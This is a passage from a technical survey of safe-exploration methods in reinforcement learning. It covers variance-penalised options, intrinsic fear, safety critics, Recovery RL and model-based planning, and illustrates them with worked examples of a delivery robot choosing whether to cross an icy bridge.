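Here s₀ and o₀ are the first state and first option of an episode, and ψ sets how heavily unpredictability is penalized. Suppose one choice is worth 40 with no variance and another is worth 45 with a variance of 75. The second scores higher than the first at ψ = 0.05 (45 − 3.75 = 41.25) but lower at ψ = 0.1 (45 − 7.5 = 37.5).

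The agent improves an option's internal policy by adjusting its parameters, θ, after each step:

θ ← θ + α [ ∇log π(a|s,o) × (Q(s,o,a) − Q(s,o)) − ψ ∇log π(a₀|s₀,o₀) × δ₀² ]

The symbol ∇log π stands for the change in the parameters that would make an action more likely. The first term is the ordinary option-critic update, which makes the latest action more likely if its value is above the option's average. The second term, which is new, makes the first action of the episode, a₀, less likely in proportion to its squared TD error, δ₀².

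The penalty doesn't change the rule for ending an option. In the derivation, δ is the reward received plus the average future value after the action, minus the action's estimated value. Ending the option earlier or later changes that future value and the action's estimated value by the same amount, so δ stays the same. The penalty doesn't change the policy over options either. Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that safety is handled within each option, so the upper level is free to pick whichever option has the highest expected reward.

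This restriction is serious for the robot at the icy bridge. The robot decides whether to start crossing, how to place its steps, and when to give up, but the penalty directly affects only how it places its steps. If a designer had fixed those steps by hand, the penalty would have nothing to adjust.

The derivation also misses the danger of landing in a bad state. It averages over the possible next states, so when the estimates are correct, δ varies only with the randomness of the immediate reward. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of putting the robot in the river, with no immediate loss but no further earnings. By the formal definition, that step has zero variance. The program that Jain and colleagues ran does capture this danger. It computes δ from the state the agent actually reached, so a slide into the river would produce a large error. In the program, however, the ending rule does affect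 the variance, since it can change the value of one possible next state more than another. The result about the ending rule, which is exact for the formal definition, is therefore only approximate for the program.

### Four rooms with a frozen patch

The main test used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a patch of slippery "frozen" cells on one of the routes. The agent started each episode in a random cell and had four options to learn. Each move went in a random direction with probability 0.2. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching a fixed goal and no reward for entering ordinary cells. In the 2018 version, entering a frozen cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15. The 2021 version drew this reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 15, which raised the variance from 75 to 225.

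Frozen cells therefore did not lower the agent's reward on average, so the plain option-critic had no reason to avoid the patch and used both hallways about equally. With the penalty, the agent mostly took the hallway without frozen cells, and its returns varied less from trial to trial. In the 2021 version, Jain and colleagues trained each type of agent from scratch 50 times, for 500 episodes each. They also varied ψ while holding the other settings fixed, and found that ψ = 0.1 gave the highest average return and a much smaller spread.

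By a rough calculation, the penalty for stepping onto a frozen cell is 22.5 when ψ = 0.1 and the variance is 225. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent about to collect the reward of 50 would lose the same amount by arriving about 60 steps late. The 2018 settings, with ψ = 0.05 and a variance of 75, give a penalty of 3.75, equivalent to a delay of about 8 steps.

The random starting cells probably matter a great deal. The penalty applies only to the first state-option pair of an episode, but because episodes can start anywhere, it eventually applies in every cell. An agent that starts beside the patch learns not to step onto it. Walking up to the patch then wastes time, so ordinary reward learning can teach the agent to choose the other hallway from further away. A delivery robot that starts every trip at the same depot would not benefit in this way, because the penalty would cover only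 the first step out of the depot, where there may be no ice. Jain and colleagues list extending the penalty to every pair along the route as future work.

They argue for using options partly because a hierarchy will be safe if every part of it respects the safety conditions. Yet small risks add up. If ten options run in a row and each fails 1% of the time, at least one will fail almost 10% of the time. In the four-rooms experiment, no single option was safe everywhere. Each had learned to avoid the patch from some parts of the grid, and the combined policy behaved more sensibly than the individual options. An agent that used one of those options outside its usual area could still walk onto the ice.

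Jain and colleagues set out to reduce visits to risky states during learning, but they counted visits to the frozen cells in 80 test trials after training. The narrower spread of returns during training suggests that the agent also went there less often then, but neither result gives the total number of visits during training.

### A puddle and a pole

In the 2021 version, a second test replaced the grid with a continuous square, one unit on each side. The agent moved 0.05 at a time, with some random drift, towards a goal in one corner. A square puddle in the middle, 0.4 units on each side, gave random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8. With two options and ψ = 0.015, the agent went round the puddle more often than the plain option-critic did, and its returns varied less over 50 trials. So the method also works when the agent can't store a separate entry for every state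 and has to generalise from similar ones.

The 2018 version had a different second test, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Jain and colleagues found that a penalty of ψ = 0.25 reduced the spread of returns and sped up learning. This result is harder to interpret as avoidance of noisy places, because the reward is the same on every step until the pole falls. Part of the variation in δ must come from the agent's changing estimates, or from its coarse description of the state, which sorted the pole's angle into only three bins. An angle near the edge of a bin may be much more dangerous than one in the middle, but the agent treats them as the same.

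### Three Atari games

The largest tests used three Atari games: *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar* and *Q\*bert*. The baseline was A2OC, a version of the option-critic that uses a neural network and charges the agent a small fee for switching options. Each agent learned four options over 80 million frames. Jain and colleagues then averaged its scores over 100 games and five training runs. Standard deviations are in brackets:

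| ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q\*bert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

At the best setting for each game, the penalty raised the average score by 19% in *Ms. Pacman*, 22% in *Amidar* and 5% in *Q\*bert*. In *Q\*bert* it also cut the standard deviation by 45%. These gains probably overstate the benefit somewhat, since the best setting differs between games and picking the highest of several noisy scores favours the penalty. The scores are also sensitive to ψ. A value of 0.10 helped in two games and lowered the score in the third, and 0.15 cut the *Q\*bert* score by 91%.

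A larger penalty didn't reliably make the scores more predictable, either. In *Ms. Pacman* the spread rose at ψ = 0.05, fell at 0.10 and 0.15, and rose again at 0.25. The most consistent *Q\*bert* agent in the table scored only 298, and its scores varied little because it played so badly. Jain and colleagues attribute the poor results at high ψ to too much caution and too little exploration.

For *Ms. Pacman*, they also compared sample games frame by frame. The agent with the penalty ate all four power pellets, which make the ghosts flee, before it lost its first life, while the baseline agent ate one. They suggest that the penalty helped the agent recognise where the variation in its rewards came from. That may be right, but eating the pellets also makes bonus points available, and a penalty on variable rewards could equally have led the agent to avoid them. A count of lives lost per game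 would be better evidence about safety than one pair of games.

In *Q\*bert*, the best published score in their comparison, about 21,300, belonged to A3C, an agent that used primitive actions and no safety penalty.

### Variance and harm

A variance penalty treats good and bad surprises alike. It would penalize a street where the robot sometimes finds a large tip, but not one where it loses exactly 15 on every trip, because a certain loss has zero variance. The frozen cells in the 2018 simulation have an average reward of zero and a variance of 75. The ordinary value estimate does count the certain loss, so the agent may still avoid it, but only if the rest of the trip doesn't make up for it. Variance is a useful sign of danger where accidents are the main source of uncertainty.

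Even there, the agent has to experience the danger before it can learn to avoid it. On the damp bridge, where each crossing has a 1-in-1,000 risk of an accident with a reward of −10,000, the true variance of the crossing is about 100,000. At ψ = 0.1, the penalty for that variance would be 10,000, more than enough to make the agent avoid the bridge. But safe crossings produce no TD error, so the measured variance stays at zero until the first accident.

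Early in training, the penalty can also discourage safe actions whose value the agent hasn't yet learned. Jain and colleagues want the penalty to measure randomness in the environment, which remains however much the agent learns, but a TD error is also large when the agent's estimate is wrong. Suppose the estimates start at zero and an episode begins beside the goal. If the agent steps into the goal and earns 50, the squared error is 2,500, over ten times the variance of a frozen cell. At ψ = 0.1 the penalty is 250, far more than the reward term can offset, so the update makes the successful step less likely. With the step size of 0.5 that they used for value estimates, the error halves on each visit, and by the third arrival its square has dropped to 156. The agents in the experiments clearly overcame this, but it would be a drawback in a task where the agent seldom finds the goal.

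One remedy Jain and colleagues suggest is to start with a small ψ and raise it over time, so that the agent explores freely at first and becomes careful later. That suits a simulator well, but on a real bridge most of the accidents would happen early, when the agent has the least protection.

### Variance over the whole route

Jain and Precup, in *Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance*, removed the restriction to the first pair. Their agent estimates the variance of the return, which is the whole discounted sum of rewards from a given point onwards. Write z for a state-option pair, a for the next primitive action, and z′ and a′ for the pair and action that follow. The variance σ then obeys

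σ(z,a) = E[ δ² + γ²σ(z′,a′) ]

The uncertainty from the current step onward is the uncertainty of that step plus the discounted uncertainty of all later steps. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The agent can learn σ the same way it learns values, by correcting an estimate after every step.

This lets the agent detect risk before reaching it. If the agent is ten steps from a frozen cell with a variance of 225 and is certain to enter it, σ is already 0.99²⁰ × 225, or about 184. The earlier method would apply no penalty at that point.

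Jain and Precup subtract ψσ from the value, and here the penalty reaches all three kinds of decision. It changes the steps inside an option, the choice of the next option, and the ending rule. An option becomes more likely to end where its return varies more than the average for the options available there. On the icy bridge, with the way back as slippery as the way forward, the variances are roughly:

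| Steps already taken | Variance of going on | Variance of turning back and taking the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,730 | 990 |
| 2 | 2,390 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 1,860 | 2,180 |

The robot should turn back after one or two steps and go on after three, and maximizing expected reward alone would lead to the same decisions. When the reward for an accident is bad enough, the choice with the higher average reward often also has the lower variance, so penalizing variance only strengthens a preference the agent would have learned anyway. The penalty changes the decision when the average rewards are close, as they are on the frozen cells.

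The variance penalty can also make the agent avoid an option for longer after an accident. In their grid test, Jain and Precup used a step size of 0.15 for values, 0.05 for variances and ψ = 0.1. With those settings on the damp bridge, and each crossing treated as one step, an accident lowers the value estimate to about −1,490. The robot then crosses only occasionally, while exploring. Without the penalty, 36 safe crossings raise the estimate back above the 5 the robot expects from the road, and it resumes crossing every time. With the penalty, it would need about 227. The penalty does not help the robot learn sooner that the bridge is dangerous.

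The tests again used four rooms with a patch of random rewards in one hallway. The agent with the penalty took the longer route that avoided the patch, and its returns varied much less across 50 trials. This is an indirect measure, because each trial trains a new agent and the spread therefore includes differences between agents, while the penalty concerns how much one agent's results vary from run to run. Jain and Precup also measured that variation directly by running each trained policy 100 times from every starting cell and averaging the results over 25 policies. Variance was lower with the penalty. Without it, variance was high mainly for starting cells whose route to the goal led through the patch.

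They also tried the method on two simulated bodies, a running "half cheetah" and a humanoid that has to stand up. Over ten training runs, the penalty made performance more consistent between runs, but this doesn't show whether the bodies fell less often.

### Limits on the cost of an option

Unlike a penalty, a limit sets how much risk is acceptable. Jain and colleagues considered bounding controllability but decided against it, because someone would have to supply the number or make assumptions about the environment. A bound on variance is hard to choose because few people could say whether a delivery robot should be allowed a variance of 75 or 225. A limit on collisions is easier to discuss, and it counts harm directly, so an unexpected tip doesn't count toward it.

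To apply such a limit to options, the agent can keep a second estimate for each state-option pair, K(s,o), for the cost it expects from that point on. It updates this estimate just as it updates the value, with the cost c that built up while the option ran in place of the reward:

K(s,o) ← K(s,o) + α [ c + γᵏK(s′,o′) − K(s,o) ]

Here o′ is the option the agent chooses next. The policy over options picks the option with the highest value among those whose expected cost is within the limit. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, the correct expected cost of crossing on ice is 0.41, so a limit of 0.1 rules it out.

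The agent has to apply the cost limit of 0.1 to the whole trip. Suppose a trip offers three shortcuts with expected costs of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03. Each is below the limit, but together they total 0.14. The agent can combine the third shortcut with either of the others, but it can't take the first two together because they total 0.11. Options make it easier to stay within the limit, because the agent can compare whole routes at the upper level using its cost estimates for the parts of each route.

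The estimates still come from experience. If K starts at zero, the robot may cross on ice until it has an accident. With a step size of 1/8, the first accident raises the estimate to 0.125, above the limit of 0.1. Two safe crossings in a row during exploration would then lower it to about 0.096 and reopen the bridge, and on ice this has a 35% chance of happening. With a limit of 0.2, one accident wouldn't close the bridge. How well a limit on expected cost protects the robot therefore depends on how accurate its cost estimates are, and they are least accurate early in learning.

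### Learning where an option may start

With either the penalty or the cost limit, the agent can still choose the risky option. A starting set can make that option unavailable, but neither the original option-critic nor its two safer variants use starting sets. Jain and colleagues suggest restricted starting sets as a subject for later work on safety.

The main appeal of a starting set is usually that the agent has fewer options to consider in each state. To use the set for safety, the agent could learn it from its own attempts. Each time an option ends, the agent records where the option began and whether it finished without a violation. The agent then fits a classifier, a learned rule that estimates the chance of success from the features of the starting state, and allows the option only where this chance is high enough.

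Removing states from an option's starting set after an accident could prevent many of the accidents that come from exploring. A robot that has learned to prefer the road but still explores with ε = 0.1 has about 20 accidents in 1,000 icy trips. If it removes icy states from the starting set after its first accident and explores only among the remaining options, it has no more accidents of this kind.

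The number of accidents the robot has before it learns to avoid dangerous states depends on what it assumes about states it hasn't tried. With an optimistic starting set, which includes every state until the option fails there, the robot discovers all the useful crossings but has at least one accident in each kind of dangerous state. If the classifier can recognise ice, one accident may be enough to exclude all the icy bridges. If it can't, the robot may have an accident on each icy bridge before excluding it, or it may exclude the dry bridges too.

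A pessimistic starting set includes only states where the option has already been shown to work reliably. To be 95% confident that a crossing succeeds more than 95% of the time, the robot needs 59 crossings without a failure. As with pessimistic starting estimates, the robot can't collect this evidence itself, so it must come from another source.

Starting sets are especially hard to learn while the option itself is still improving. An untrained robot may fall off a dry bridge because it walks badly. If it then removes dry bridges from the starting set, it will never discover that it can cross them once it has learned to walk. Retrying the option occasionally would correct this mistake, but the robot would also retry the icy bridge unless it could tell whether clumsiness or ice had caused a fall.

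## Simulations that try to learn more from each accident

After the robot first meets a danger, how many more accidents it needs to learn to avoid it depends partly on its step size, α. Suppose again that it values the icy crossing at 10 and the road at 5, and that an accident brings a reward of −100. With α = 0.1, one accident lowers the estimate to 10 + 0.1 × (−100 − 10) = −1, and the robot switches to the road. With α = 0.01, the first accident lowers it only to 8.9, and four more in a row lower it to 7.8, 6.7, 5.7 and 4.6, so the robot needs five accidents before it prefers the road. Since 41% of icy crossings fail, five accidents take about 12 crossings, and the safe crossings in between barely change the result.

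But a large step size makes the robot overreact to bad luck. Suppose another bridge fails only one time in 100. Crossing it is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the robot should keep using it. With α = 0.1, a single accident lowers the estimate to about −1, and the robot switches to the road. With α = 0.01, the estimate stays well above 5, so the robot keeps crossing the bridge.

The larger step size also doesn't prevent accidents caused by exploration, which at ε = 0.1 still happen about twice per 100 icy trips. It prevents four accidents at the start, but exploration causes another four within about 200 icy trips.

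### Why neural networks repeat old mistakes

So far the robot has kept its estimates in a table. An accident on ice changes the entry for ice, which then stays the same until the robot crosses on ice again. A table is impractical when the state is a camera image or a long list of joint angles, so many agents use a neural network instead. The network produces all the estimates from one shared set of parameters, so an update for one state can shift the estimates for others.

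Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed how an agent that has learned to avoid a disaster can repeat it once disasters become rare. They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. As the agent gets better at avoiding a disaster, disasters make up a smaller share of the samples. If the buffer holds only recent experience, they eventually drop out. With no examples to keep them low, the network's value estimates for those states can drift upwards until the agent tries the fatal action again. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because it leaves the buffer along with the accident.

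Even if an agent keeps every experience, accidents become a smaller share of its data, only more slowly. If it has 20 accidents early on and then takes 200,000 safe steps, about one sample in 10,000 is an accident.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately simple task. A player on a slope can move left or right, with some random drift, and earns more the higher it stands. If it goes over the top edge, it falls and the episode ends. The best policy is to go right below a certain height and left above it. A DQN soon learned a good policy, but with more training it switched to always going right, which took it over the edge. On Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a DQN kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

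Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. When a catastrophe happens, the program copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both. Because catastrophes are rare, the program can afford to keep all the danger states permanently. The network's output F(s) estimates the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within k steps, and the agent learns its action values from the target

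r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. A single accident now supplies up to k examples of danger, and half of every sample for the fear network comes from accidents, however long ago they happened.

On the slope, with k = 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, with a short warning period, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear network signaled danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole up, so Lipton and colleagues lengthened the warning period to k = 20. They also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear network, but this did no better than the plain DQN, so the agent seems to need a warning zone as well as a memory of catastrophes.

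In three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than plain DQNs. They also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* they lost about as many as the plain DQNs. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to trade lives for points. A higher score is therefore poor evidence of safety, as it was in the Atari tests of the variance penalty.

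They also proved a limit on how much fear can reduce the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the strength used in the Atari games, that is 0.005. With λ = 40, the strength used on the slope, it is 0.4, a large part of the maximum. The bound guarantees little when the best behaviour is close to the danger. The paper gives the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave until it cuts the customer.

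Intrinsic fear also can't prevent the first accident, because the danger buffer starts out empty. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) returns to fear as a signal the agent produces for itself, and relates it to how the brain uses memories of earlier encounters to judge a risk.

### Blocking actions that look too risky

Intrinsic fear makes danger less attractive, while a safety critic lets the agent reject a dangerous action outright. The critic is a learned estimate of the chance that an action will lead to a violation, either immediately or later. For an action a in a state s that is still safe, it should satisfy

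Risk(s,a) = γ E[ c′ + (1 − c′) Risk(s′,a′) ]

Here c′ is 1 if the next state is a violation and 0 if it isn't, and a′ is the agent's next action. The agent learns this estimate with the same kind of TD update it uses for values. With γ = 1, the risk is the probability of ever having a violation. With a smaller γ, violations further in the future count for less.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses such a critic in a method called SQRL. The agent first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and trains the critic there. During practice it prefers actions whose estimated risk is just below the limit, because these provide the most information about where the boundary lies. On the real task, it draws several candidate actions from its policy at each step, discards those above the risk limit and picks from the rest. If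 all of them exceed the limit, it takes the least risky one. A penalty in the learning rule also trains the policy to propose fewer risky actions.

The default settings were γ = 0.7 and a risk limit of 0.1. On the bridge with four sound planks and a rotten fifth one that gives way 41 times in 100, the critic would estimate the risk of the first step at 0.7⁵ × 0.41, or about 0.07, for a robot that keeps going. This is within the limit. The risk would be 0.098 for the second step and 0.14 for the third, so the critic would stop the robot after two planks. Walking those two does no harm because they are sound.

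Srinivasan and colleagues' first test resembled the bridge example. The agent could reach the goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safe route. After 50,000 steps of practice, it fell into the lava only 1% of the time while learning the final task. When its movement was noisy, it took the longer route with a risk limit of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a limit of 0.2.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second for 500,000 steps and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube practised for a million steps and dropped the cube less often than hands trained with any of the other methods, but an agent with no safety mechanism became better at the task.

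Srinivasan and colleagues proved that every policy the agent tries on the final task stays within the risk limit, under assumptions that they do not make for their experiments. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that practice has covered everything the agent meets later, that a safe action is always available, and that any action that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the limit. The damp bridge, which fails one time in 1,000, would break the last assumption.

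### Starting without practice

An agent with no practice environment has to train its critic while doing its actual task, and the critic is least accurate early on. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) addressed this by making the critic overestimate risk. Their training rule raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. The two adjustments roughly cancel for familiar actions, but unfamiliar ones are rated as more dangerous than the evidence alone would suggest, so the agent explores them gradually. The method also limits how much the policy can change in one update, since a critic trained on one policy's behaviour may be wrong about a very different one.

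They tested this on five simulated tasks, including driving a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs. The agent received only a yes-or-no signal of failure. It failed up to 50% less often than agents using earlier safe methods and earned comparable or better task reward. For the walking task, all the agents started from a controller that could already stand.

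Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved that if the permitted failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training steps, total failures grow no faster than √t. A hundred times as much training then brings at most about ten times as many failures, whereas an agent that keeps exploring at random at a fixed rate would have a hundred times as many.

They acknowledge that the total number of failures can't be zero, because their agent learns about danger only by failing. Even with the permitted probability of failure set to zero, their agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. In the tests with different limits, the failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limit.

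Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested two variations on the car task that provided extra information about danger. In the first, the agent started with 1,000 examples, each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. This lowered failures for every method, particularly theirs. In the second, the critic could see the car's health, which starts at 25 and drops by one for each step in a trap. The car dies at zero, so the critic gets many signs of trouble before a death. Their agent again had significantly fewer failures than the others. Seeing the car's health gives the same advantage that SafeMDP gets from measuring grip, and it depends on warning signs appearing before a failure.

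### Recovery RL

If a critic only rejects actions, the agent must find a safe alternative among its own policy's proposals. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a separate recovery policy that learns only to reduce the critic's estimate of risk, while the task policy learns only to earn reward. At every step the task policy proposes an action, and if the estimated risk of that action is above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead.

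The critic and the recovery policy begin with recorded examples of violations that the researchers produced deliberately. In the navigation tasks, for example, they placed the agent in a random position and steered it into the nearest obstacle.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
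| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations over all of online training. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. A high ratio doesn't guarantee few violations, since an agent with 100 successes and 10 violations scores about the same as one with 1,000 successes and 100 violations. But Recovery RL's total violations were also among the lowest in every simulated task.

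Without the recorded data, the agent performed much worse on the block-lifting task. Switching off updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task mattered far less, so most of what the agent knew about danger came from the recordings. It still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, which would include about 18 violations if their share was the same as in the full set.

The physical tests used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms and rather imprecise cables. The robot had to use only camera images to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times the ratio of successes to violations of the next best method. It also had more successes and fewer violations than the two other methods tested in a task where the instrument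 had to stay out of an invisible zone. Three runs is a small sample, but the results are evidence from a real robot that recorded accidents can replace some of the accidents an agent would otherwise have while learning.

The causes of the remaining violations differed by task. The recovery policy was already in control in 83% to 86% of violations in the simulated maze and in at least 95% in the block-lifting task without the moving obstacle. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, but too late or with no good way out. On the physical robot's obstacle task, the recovery policy was inactive during every violation because the critic had not detected the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

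These experiments also offer some evidence that an agent can learn faster by making fewer mistakes. A violation ends the episode, so an agent that avoids violations gets more practice at the rest of the task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the critic made learning faster and steadier on the walking task. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL usually reached good solutions sooner, although their reward curves leave out episodes with violations. But caution can also slow learning. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' tests, reward rose more slowly under a stricter limit on failures.

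### Starting from a cautious policy

A recovery policy that is still learning may fail when the agent needs it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy from the start, which comes from recorded data or a simulator and may be poor at the task. The paper's method, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the cost in each episode. Before each action, it adds the predicted cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches a set limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, if the limit is 0.1 and the running total is 0.06, a predicted cost of 0.05 would bring the sum to 0.11, ignoring discounting, so the cautious policy would take over.

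The prediction is deliberately pessimistic, with a penalty added wherever the agent is unsure what will happen. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is in fact safe and that the environment changes smoothly at a known rate. They tested SOOPER on Safety Gym, another set of simulated tasks and physical hardware, and report that in simulation it was substantially safer and performed better than competing methods. The guarantee covers expected cost, so with a limit above zero it still permits some accidents. It also requires somebody to obtain a safe policy first, which moves part of the original question to an earlier stage.

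### What an avoided accident teaches

Suppose the task policy proposes to cross on ice, and the recovery policy turns the robot back. Recovery RL stores this experience in two forms. The task policy trains on a record in which the robot proposed to cross and ended up back on the bank, so it learns that proposing the crossing makes no progress. The critic trains on the action the robot actually took, which was to turn back without an accident. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on the executed action instead of the proposed one, the agent rarely completed the task.

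Neither record shows whether the crossing would have failed. About 59 of 100 crossings that the critic blocks on ice would have been safe, but the robot never gets that information. Blocked crossings can therefore train a policy to stop requesting them, but they provide no evidence of whether the critic was right to block them.

This makes excessive caution hard to correct because, as with a pessimistic starting estimate, the agent avoids the evidence that would show it is wrong. In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

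For example, on the bridge that fails one time in 100, with α = 0.1, an accident leaves the robot with an estimate of −1 for a crossing worth 8.9. If it never explores, it takes the road from then on and loses 3.9 per trip. If it explores by crossing on 5% of trips, it needs eight safe crossings to bring the estimate back above 5, which takes about 160 trips. The chance of an accident during those eight crossings is only 8%, so retrying is worthwhile. On the icy bridge, eight crossings would cause about three accidents. After one accident the robot's estimate is −1 for both bridges, so it can't tell which one is worth another try.

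Safety critics are prone to the same error. Srinivasan and colleagues found that early in practice their critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected many safe ones. One reason is that an untrained agent acts recklessly, so even a careful step looks dangerous in its records because a reckless one usually follows. The researchers reduced the problem by training the critic on recent behaviour. Continuing to train it during the final task also gave the walking robot a significantly higher reward, but on the cube task the agent could still be too cautious.

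A critic that deliberately overestimates risk is even more prone to this problem. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if it overestimates too much, no action would pass the test and the agent would stop. They therefore let the agent draw at most 100 candidate actions. If none passes, it takes the least risky one, even though that is above the limit. This keeps the agent moving but gives up some protection early in training.

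### Counting every violation

Safety Gym, the test suite from Ray and colleagues, provides a way to compare such methods. It measures the reward and cost of an agent's current policy, as well as the agent's cost rate, which is the total cost since training began divided by the number of steps taken. The cost rate includes early accidents and those that exploration keeps causing, which a test of the finished policy would leave out.

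These results depend on when the counting of failures begins. Srinivasan and colleagues' figure of 1% covers only the final task and leaves out the falls during 50,000 steps of practice. Recovery RL's ratio leaves out the violations in the recordings. Leaving out earlier failures is reasonable if they happened in a simulator or were gentle and deliberate, but failures on the same machine at full speed should be counted.

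There is also some disagreement about whether these methods address exploration or only dampen it. One argument in their favour is that an agent learns nothing useful when it crashes into a wall again because it forgot the first crash, so preventing the repeat improves its exploration. But exploration can mean two things. An agent can vary its behaviour between episodes during training, and the total number of violations measures the harm from that quite well. It can also learn to investigate its surroundings deliberately within an episode. Random exploration is safe on average if the surroundings are safe on average, which a designer can arrange. Deliberate investigation may take the agent to unusual places that the designer never considered, and a low number of violations in training does little to predict what it will look for there.

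### From single actions to options

All the results in this section come from agents that chose primitive actions. The methods would carry over to options, but some of their settings would become unsafe.

Suppose a bridge has ten planks and the last one gives way. With a warning period of five steps, intrinsic fear would label the start of the bridge as safe. An agent that chooses every step can still turn back halfway, but one that has committed to the whole crossing needs the warning to extend back to the state where the option started.

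The discount in a safety critic causes a similar problem. With γ = 0.7, the critic estimated a risk of 0.07 for the first step towards the rotten fifth plank, although the crossing as a whole fails 41% of the time. This was harmless for a robot that checked again at every plank, but a robot that checked only once, before starting the option, would be allowed to cross. A critic for options should therefore not discount harm while the option is running. Ascari and colleagues train a critic for whole options without this discount.

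Recovery RL needs less adaptation because it already resembles a small hierarchy. Its recovery policy takes over when the risk is too high, follows its own rule for some number of steps, and returns control when the task policy proposes an acceptable action. To protect an agent with longer options, the recovery policy would have to remain able to interrupt them, and to do so while an accident could still be avoided.

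## Simulations in which the agent predicts danger with a learned model

A safety critic gives the agent one number for the risk of an action, whereas a world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. By feeding each prediction back into the model, the agent can simulate a whole behaviour before taking the first step. A second learned function, the cost model, estimates whether each predicted state is dangerous.

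A learned model could let the delivery robot discover that an icy bridge is dangerous without crossing it. Suppose the robot has slipped on ice in the depot yard, where slipping did no harm, and already knows that it must stay out of the river. If its model predicts that it will slip on the bridge too, many of its simulated crossings will end in the river. The robot has then learned about the option from experience with the option's parts. But if the robot has never encountered ice, the model can only extrapolate from dry days, and even a million simulated crossings may all end safely.

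### Planning in imagination

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plans in this way, using only camera images in most of its tests. At each decision, the agent draws 500 candidate sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each. If enough candidates stay within the cost limit, it keeps the ones with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the ones with the lowest cost. It then draws new candidates similar to those it kept, and repeats this for six rounds. Finally, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts again.

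The planner predicts the cost over 15 steps and scales it up to a whole episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one predicted violation therefore counts as about 67, far above the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues used for camera tasks. They did not set the limit to zero because small errors in the model give even safe states a slightly positive predicted cost, so the planner might have rejected every plan.

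A hazard 20 steps away doesn't show up in a 15-step plan. A second version of SafeDreamer therefore adds a learned estimate of long-term cost, much like a safety critic. A third version trains a policy on imagined runs, so the agent doesn't have to plan at every step. On five Safety Gymnasium tasks, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, with 94.3% less cost.

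Agents in these tasks start in a safe place, so an agent that never moves has a cost of zero. A low cost is therefore impressive only if the agent also completes the task.

### Choosing safe subgoals

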